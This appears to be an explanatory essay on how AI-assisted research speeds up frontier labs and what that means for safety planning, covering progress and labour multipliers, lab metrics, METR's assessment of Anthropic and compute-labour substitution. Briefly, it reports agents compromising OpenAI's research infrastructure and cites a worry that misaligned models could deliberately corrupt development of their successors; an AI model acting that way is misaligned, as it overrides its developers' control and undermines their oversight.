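# How AI-Accelerated Research Changes Safety Planning at AI Labs with Short Timelines

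## The planning problem and how AI-assisted research changes it

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their day. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better models, from choosing ideas to running training. Models now do a growing share of this work, and when capabilities advance faster as a result, the effect is called AI R&D acceleration. Labs also do safety work, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring. Until recently, those planning safety work could assume that people did the research, at a pace people could follow. The change matters most in labs with short timelines, which expect AI to be able to automate most AI R&D within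 a few years.

### How a lab makes a model

A frontier model is the result of many small improvements. Researchers think of a change (such as a different mix of training data), write the code for it, test it at small scale, and add it to a large training run if it helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, stresses that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

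| Step | What people do | What it costs in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Choose problems, form hypotheses, decide which ideas get compute | Very little |
| Code | Write and debug experiments, build datasets and training environments | Little, unless AI agents write the code |
| Small experiments | Design them, watch for crashes, interpret the results | A great deal in total; single runs can last weeks |
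| Final training run | Watch the run, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour | The largest single job, often lasting months |
| Testing | Write evaluations, attack the model on purpose, judge the results | Moderate |
| Release | Decide whether to release and to whom, watch for misuse | Continuous, for as long as customers use the model |

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides the human part of the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses and set priorities, and research engineers, who write the code and keep the experiments running. AI has taken on more of the engineers' work than the scientists'. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents using a task list from the research institute Epoch AI. The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every category between January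 and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

Labs also have to divide their compute among the final training run (training compute), trying out ideas (experiment compute), running AI agents that do research (research inference compute), and serving customers. Better methods let labs do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

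Some capability gains don't require a new full training run, as Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and that better prompts or scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools and splits up its tasks) often need no retraining. A model can therefore become more capable after its safety tests without a new full training run to prompt retesting.

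### A deadline that depends on capabilities

The planning problem for an AI lab is to have adequate safeguards working before its models reach dangerous capability levels, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems or to help someone make a biological weapon. The lab must do this with limited staff, limited compute and a limited lead over its nearest rival, measured in months. Planning is difficult because safeguards take calendar time to build, while the deadline depends on capabilities, and nobody knows in advance when a model will reach a dangerous level.

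Safety work has to be ready before a model's public release. Toner and colleagues found that labs often use a new model for their own AI R&D before anyone outside sees it, and a dangerous model can do damage during this internal deployment or even during training. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. OpenAI then confined the model to higher-security research environments while experiments on it were still running.

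The lead is probably the hardest of the three resources to measure. Davidson pointed out that labs can estimate roughly how much compute their rivals will have and when, but cannot see their rivals' progress in algorithms. A lab that merely suspects a rival of a sudden software advance may decide, perhaps wrongly, that it no longer has time to be cautious.

### Three assumptions that AI-assisted research breaks

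A plan written in calendar years works if each year brings roughly the same amount of capability progress. In his 2023 talk, Davidson asked what would happen if AI did all the cognitive work of a lab's researchers and software progress ran ten times faster. Training algorithms had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so at ten times that pace, one year would bring four orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to something close to GPT-4 in twelve months. He presented it as a real possibility, not a forecast, and took seriously the obstacles that might prevent it, above all that large experiments take weeks or months.

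Much smaller accelerations are enough to spoil a plan. The progress multiplier measures how many times faster capabilities advance with AI help than without it. At a progress multiplier of two, a two-year safety project has to cope with the models that its planners expected after four years. The labour multiplier, which measures how many times more research work the staff get done, is usually larger, and most of the figures that labs publish are closer to this. A planner who treats a fourfold gain in researchers' output as fourfold progress will therefore badly overestimate how fast capabilities will advance.

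Plans also tend to treat skilled people as the scarce input. A lab counts its safety researchers, estimates what they can do and hires more if it can. Davidson used a toy calculation to illustrate why this might stop making sense. The chips that train a model able to do all of a lab's research could afterwards run about 40 million forward passes per second (a forward pass is one step of computation, roughly enough to produce a fragment of a word). If the model needed a thousand passes to match one second of a human expert's thought, this would amount to 40,000 researchers working around the clock, compared with the hundreds who advanced the state of the art at the labs of the time.

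The scarcity moves to the parts of research that AI has not sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that human code review became a bottleneck once the volume of AI-written code surged. The essay cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. For now, people also keep an advantage in research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. How much a safety team can do therefore depends less than it used to on its headcount, and more on its share of compute and the hours its experienced members have for checking results.

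The remaining assumption is that people must do safety research. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result is impressive, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents are also best suited to problems with a numerical score, which a lot of safety work lacks.

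A deeper difficulty is that the systems doing the research are the same kind of system whose trustworthiness is in doubt. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. Davidson worried that slightly misaligned models could deliberately corrupt the development process so that their successors were misaligned too. People may end up doing a small part of automated safety research, but somebody still has to establish that the rest is sound.

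### From Good to the labs' own statements

The mathematician I. J. Good argued for this idea before any of these companies existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People who quote Good often omit that condition.

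Good's argument gave no rates or quantities, so it could not be used to set a schedule. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, presented in draft in early 2023, supplied some. It treats AI progress as growth in effective compute, the product of software quality and physical computing power. Davidson asked how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this required 10,000 times more effective compute. In his simulation, the transition took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five when AI automated part of the research and the wider economy along the way. Across many runs with varied inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs taking under ten months and another tenth more than a decade.

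A range that wide gives little guidance on timing. The framework's lasting contribution was to treat AI's help with research as something that increases gradually, starting well before AI surpasses people at everything. Its dates have held up less well. Its median estimate for AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, whereas OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal, by March 2028.

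By 2026 the labs were describing the process as already under way in their own work. Anthropic wrote in June that AI was speeding up its development work, and that an AI able to build its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

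### What "recursive self-improvement" means

People use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for at least three different things. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to fully autonomous improvement. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, where an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, where the labs' productivity compounds.

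The research literature also uses "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that the vocabulary groups together very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) would reserve the term for gains that continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

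For planning it is better to drop the phrase and say which of these one means:

- **Partial speed-up.** AI does some of the research tasks and people do the rest. This is where the labs are now.
- **Full automation.** AI can do all of AI R&D, at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost. A lab might still employ people in it, out of caution or because the law requires it.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** Progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contributions, with human labour and compute held fixed.

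Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, although Good inferred one from it, because a fully automated lab can still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration can also sustain itself without full automation if the feedback is strong enough. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak for this but is growing.

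Davidson observed that progress could run ten times faster for a while and then fizzle out, but a lab whose safeguards were not ready would be in trouble long before the slowdown. Even a partial speed-up changes the dates in a safety plan. Full automation also raises the question of who checks the work, and if acceleration becomes self-sustaining, the recent trend is a poor guide to the next date in the plan.

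### Why short timelines make it harder

Suppose a lab expects its models to reach a dangerous level in 24 months at the present pace, and needs 18 months to secure its systems against foreign state-backed thieves. It appears to have six months to spare. If AI help doubles the pace of progress from today, the models will reach that level in 12 months, and the lab should have started six months ago. AI may also shorten the security work, but writing code twice as fast doesn't double the speed of buying hardware or changing how hundreds of people work. If the dangerous level were ten years away, the same doubling would leave the lab time to notice and correct its error.

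If labs wait for better evidence before committing scarce staff, it may come too late. Toner and colleagues list the abilities that AI R&D requires, from software engineering up to setting research strategy, and warn that data on the highest ones may not appear until shortly before full automation. They also found that experts who expect rapid progress and experts who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary findings. The first group can interpret a success as the start of an acceleration, while the second can interpret it as the last easy task before progress stalls. Despite this, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that extreme scenarios are possible and justify preparing now.

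Some protections take far longer than 18 months to put in place. Anthropic wants developers to be able to verify that their rivals have slowed down or paused. In its essay, it notes that comparable arms-control regimes took decades to build and says there isn't that much time.

Starting early has serious drawbacks. If the plateau comes, the lab will have used staff time and given up part of its lead to prepare for a danger that arrives late or in some other form, and to do work that future AI systems might have done with less effort. These are good reasons to delay work that a lab can finish in a few weeks, but much weaker reasons to delay work that takes years, because a lab that starts too late cannot make up the lost time.

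## Measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's research

The dates in a safety plan depend on the progress multiplier. Nobody can observe it directly, because there is no copy of the lab working without AI to compare against, so planners have to infer it from things they can count. The things that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, are the least closely related to progress.

An estimate that starts from activity needs two conversions. One turns faster tasks into a labour multiplier, and it depends on how much of people's time each task used to take. If a task took up a share *w* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times faster, then

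labour multiplier = 1 ÷ (the sum of *w* ÷ *s* over all tasks).

Suppose writing code took 40% of researchers' time before AI (an invented figure), and AI makes it eight times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The labour multiplier is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 8), or about 1.5. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the multiplier would only reach about 1.7. The speedup in research progress is usually smaller still, because experiments need compute as well as people.

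A lab can also work backwards from its models' progress by measuring how fast they are improving, comparing that rate with an earlier period's, and estimating how much of the change comes from AI. This is closer to what planners want to know, but the estimate comes late.

### Code volume

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 80% covers lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. It may be slightly too low because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files.

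The eightfold figure, by contrast, is too high, and Anthropic itself calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It counts lines of code, so an agent that writes 200 lines to do what an engineer would have done in 50 raises the figure without doing more work.

AI also does work that nobody would have paid people to do. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so planners would be wrong to count them as four years saved.

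Another weakness of code share is that it is approaching its maximum. Once AI writes nearly all of the code, the share can't rise much further, even if the research keeps getting faster.

### Agent hours and the share of work that AI leads

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, total agent time was less than total human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

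Running time doesn't show that OpenAI had quadrupled its research staff, because it includes failed attempts and duplicated work. It would also fall if a better model finished the same job in half the time. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a somewhat closer measure of research progress. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025. With more chips, researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

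In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method. The index grades work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

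Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. This let it grade far more work than people could have read, but it makes the result harder to trust. A Claude model may overrate work by another Claude model, or miss the same errors the other model missed. If Anthropic switches to a newer rater, the index could change even if the work hasn't. Written records are also incomplete. For example, a researcher who spends the afternoon deciding that a result is wrong may leave little trace on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method that would let other labs publish comparable figures.

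Researchers could fix some of these problems by grading a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's grades, and by having each new rater regrade the old records.

Even an accurate index would measure only who does the work, and a planner also needs to know how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% corresponded to 26% of researchers' former working time, and supervising Claude took no time, those tasks alone would give a labour multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The tasks on which Claude only collaborates would raise this figure and the hours spent on supervision would lower it, but the index doesn't measure either effect.

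### What researchers believe

Surveying staff avoids some of these problems, because people can account for quality, supervision and wasted effort. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work done only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic found the estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

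By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a speedup of the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

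METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reviewers cited the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys.

The last objection comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

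The trial's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is out of date because it used tools from early 2025. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. Many participants had also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks that AI would speed up most. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than its original trial found. The original trial is still a reason to be wary of self-reports, because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

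METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold median. Some of the gap may be real, because people at a frontier lab get the strongest models early and have a lot of practice with them. But they also work for the company that sells the product, and most of them presumably joined because they expected it to be powerful. I would put more weight on changes in their answers between polls than on the level, but only if the lab asks the same people the same question each time.

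### Whether agents finish the tasks

Task records don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

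Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as successful only if the agent had clearly completed the task without needing correction. OpenAI counted tasks as successes even when a person had stepped in, so planners can't compare the two companies' rates directly. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include much of the research where success is hardest to define.

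A more general problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They tend to give an agent tasks they think it can do, which raises its success rate. As they come to trust it, they delegate harder tasks, so the rate may stall or even fall while the agent is becoming more useful. Grouping tasks by difficulty helps, but only if the difficulty estimates are accurate.

To turn a success rate into a speed-up, a lab needs to know how much human time each attempt takes. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the researcher spends one hour on instructions and checking. If the researcher has to do the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is 1 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.8 hours, which makes the task about 2.1 times faster. If the researcher spends two hours on instructions and checking instead of one, the speed-up drops to about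 1.6. This speed-up is the *s* in the formula for the labour multiplier, and it is very sensitive to checking time, which neither company has published.

### Controlled tests

A controlled test gives every model the same task, so differences in their results can't come from the choice of task. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

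Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. METR has tested agents on code with much less room for improvement, taken from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, by which time contributors had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds.

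METR wanted to find the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Agents are better value below that budget because they tend to find the easy improvements cheaply. They then tend to run out of ideas while people keep going, so people are better value above it. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied around 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which METR put at very roughly $2,500.

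In METR's preliminary runs, the horizons were between zero and $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending. At METR's price for human work, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of little more than 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR re-tested their final code and found that the gains were statistical noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although the project's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' changes.

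One test gives 52 times and the other about 1%, on broadly the same kind of task. I think the NanoGPT result is the better guide to a frontier lab's core training code, which skilled people have also spent years improving. But labs also have plenty of code that nobody has had time to optimise, and Anthropic's test may be the fairer comparison for that code.

The NanoGPT test has its own biases. It measures agents working alone, but researchers at the labs mostly use them as assistants, and a person with an agent may do much better than either would alone. METR's agents had continuous access to expensive hardware, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR suspects its setup was inefficient, though it doubts a better one would change the horizons dramatically. Newer models might also do better. But if a developer has already trained its models on the NanoGPT problem,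 the results could be a poor guide to problems the models haven't seen.

Deciding what to work on is very different from optimising code. To test this kind of judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better suggestion. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

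This result does not by itself show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers' judgement was poor. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, about two-thirds would have to be poor for the models to win half of the comparisons overall. That seems unlikely in a competent research team.

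Anthropic cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison between models and people, and says it is mainly useful for comparing models over time. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months probably matters most to planners. It suggests that models are getting better at noticing when a researcher has gone wrong, which could be useful well before they can direct research themselves.

### The pace of capability gains

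The most direct outside estimate of a lab's acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens for the work.

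METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. This is close to the twofold acceleration that Anthropic uses as a criterion in its safety policy. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score grew before and after October 2025. Its answer depends a good deal on which models and methods go into the comparison:

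| Estimated speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main estimate, using Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| About 1.7 times | Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with models from all developers included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks |

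METR offers two possible explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The scores themselves are also open to doubt. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. An index point might also represent a different amount of progress at the top of the scale than at the bottom, so twice as many points a year might not mean twice the progress.

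To get from the pace of gains to the progress multiplier, one has to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its guess is that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If *g* is the new pace relative to the old one, and *a* is AI's share of the increase, then

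progress multiplier = *g* ÷ (1 + (1 − *a*) × (*g* − 1)).

If the pace is 2 and the share is 80%, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without the extra AI help, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the true pace is 1.3, the multiplier is about 1.2, and if it is 3, about 2.1. These multipliers are probably a little low because the formula ignores the help researchers already had from AI in the earlier period.

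The distinction matters when comparing METR's figure with Anthropic's own. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A multiplier of 1.7 is consistent with that, even though the overall pace has roughly doubled. It is also far below the self-reported gain of 12 from Slack polls at the company that month, which would have led a planner who used it in a schedule to expect a year's progress every month.

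It is hard to know how far to trust METR's estimate because outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

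The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the team did not set out to find this result. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company, so applying it to other labs would be rash.

### Naam's objection: more automation, the same pace

Two months before METR's report, futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* examined the public evidence and reached a different conclusion. Naam argued that automation had increased without speeding up progress. If AI was doing much more of the research while models were still improving at the old pace, the labs' impressive figures could not mean what many people took them to mean.

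*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog noahpinion, summarises Naam's argument. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. AI research also has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and faster progress will need exponentially more compute and money. Naam calculated that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to be self-sustaining. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

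Naam is right that automating work doesn't necessarily speed up research, and his argument is a good corrective to quoting the share of code written by AI as a measure of progress. But a steady pace of progress is weaker evidence against an AI speedup than it looks. If ideas are getting harder to find, as he believes, progress should have slowed unless something compensated, and that could have been AI as well as more staff and compute. The progress multiplier compares current progress with what would have happened without AI, so it can be well above one even if this year's progress matches last year's.

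The claim that the pace hasn't changed also looks weaker since METR's report, because METR had data on unreleased Anthropic models and Naam did not. Thezvi, who disagrees with Naam about almost everything else here, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The newer internal models make that reading hard to maintain, at least for Anthropic. But Noahpinion points out that believing METR involves a lot of guesswork, because the index is Anthropic's own and much of the data is secret.

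Naam's calculation about self-sustaining feedback matters less to most safety planners, whose dates move even with a partial speed-up.

### What a lab should track

The pace of capability gains is the best of these measures, but labs can see it only after they have trained the models, so they also need earlier signs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Labs already publish some of this information, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither of the companies it reviews has proposed thresholds at which such metrics would trigger limits.

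Seven of the metrics seem most useful to someone planning safety work:

- **Compute efficiency.** How much less compute does the lab need each year to reach a fixed score? This tracks progress directly, and the lab should report training and inference separately.
- **Performance on AI R&D tasks.** The lab should compare safety tasks with capabilities tasks, to see whether AI is getting better at one faster than the other. Current tests mostly cover software engineering, so it will need new ones for choosing and judging research ideas.
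- **Researchers' time.** Time-tracking software can show how many hours go to coding, planning and checking AI's work. These are the weights that the labour multiplier needs, but collecting them raises privacy concerns.
- **The division of compute.** A shift towards running agents inside the lab suggests that AI is doing more of the research. The lab first has to build a system for classifying how it uses compute.
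- **Staff surveys.** These are cheap, and they can compare safety teams with other teams. They should run on a regular schedule.
- **Defects in AI-generated work.** The lab records what share of AI's code and analyses turn out to be faulty, and how closely people had reviewed them. Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the most laborious metrics, but it shows whether review is keeping up.
- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions.** Each time the lab sets a research agenda, starts a major training run or deploys a model, it asks those involved what AI contributed and how much people checked.

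## Finding out whether labour or compute limits progress

A lab that knows its labour multiplier still has to work out how much progress the extra labour produces. That depends on whether labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

The simplest answer comes from Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-week research project consists of six weeks of people's work (having ideas, writing code, interpreting results) and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people's work ten times faster, that part shrinks to 0.6 weeks and the project takes 4.6 weeks, making it about 2.2 times faster. Even if the people's work took no time, the experiments would still take four weeks, so the project could never go more than 2.5 times faster.

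This calculation treats the four weeks as fixed, but a team with plenty of labour might run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, or skip those whose results it can predict. Planners therefore need a formula in which labour can replace some of the compute.

### How far labour can stand in for compute

Economists use the constant-elasticity production function for this:

output = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

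Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and output is the amount of useful research they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The number r sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

If the elasticity is above one, a lab with enough labour can do without more compute. If it is below one, the lab needs both, and adding only labour eventually stops helping. If it is exactly one (r = 0), the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), and extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

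The table shows what happens to output when a is 0.5, compute stays the same and labour grows.

| r | Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law again, for a project that spends half its time on experiments that never get faster.

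The best and worst rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, and by a factor of five with a hundred times. This makes planning harder, because a lab whose AI help is still modest will see similar results whichever row applies to it. By the time the difference is obvious, the lab's research may already be moving very fast.

The ceilings also depend on the weight a. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling in the middle row from 5.7 to about 2.4. The ceilings apply only while compute stays fixed, and they double if compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, so a lab limited by compute would keep improving, at a pace set largely by its chip deliveries.

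The formula also treats labour as one quantity, which overstates AI's contribution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits research into many tasks that depend on one another. In its model, better technology adds to research both by getting more AI work from each chip and by leaving fewer tasks that only people can do. If a lab runs ten times as many coding agents but people still choose every experiment, it has ten times the labour for coding but not ten times the labour in the table's sense. The paper acknowledges that experiment compute could be a further bottleneck, but leaves it out of the model.

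### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the labs' own choices. They estimated headcount, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 data points. They assumed that AI did no significant research work in those years.

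The method uses the fact that compute became much cheaper over the period while researchers did not. If compute can easily replace labour, labs should have raised compute per employee by a larger percentage than the price of compute fell relative to wages. If progress requires both, compute per employee should have risen by a smaller percentage.

Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58 when they measured compute in the ordinary way, as the number of calculations a lab can buy. That would make the two easy to substitute for each other, with no ceiling on what extra labour could achieve.

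They then tried a version based on near-frontier experiments, which assumes that researchers learn little about huge models from testing tiny ones, so their experiments must grow with the lab's biggest models. This version counts how many frontier-sized training runs a lab could do with its research compute. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

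Data on the same labs and spending support opposite conclusions about what limits progress, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments near the frontier.

Both estimates are also less precise than they look. With error estimates that allow for bad data, a rough 95% range for the ordinary version extends down to about 1.3, which still means labour and compute are substitutes. The range for the near-frontier version extends up to about 0.7, the value in the middle row of the table. A planner who trusts the near-frontier version could therefore still expect unlimited labour to yield more than a fivefold gain.

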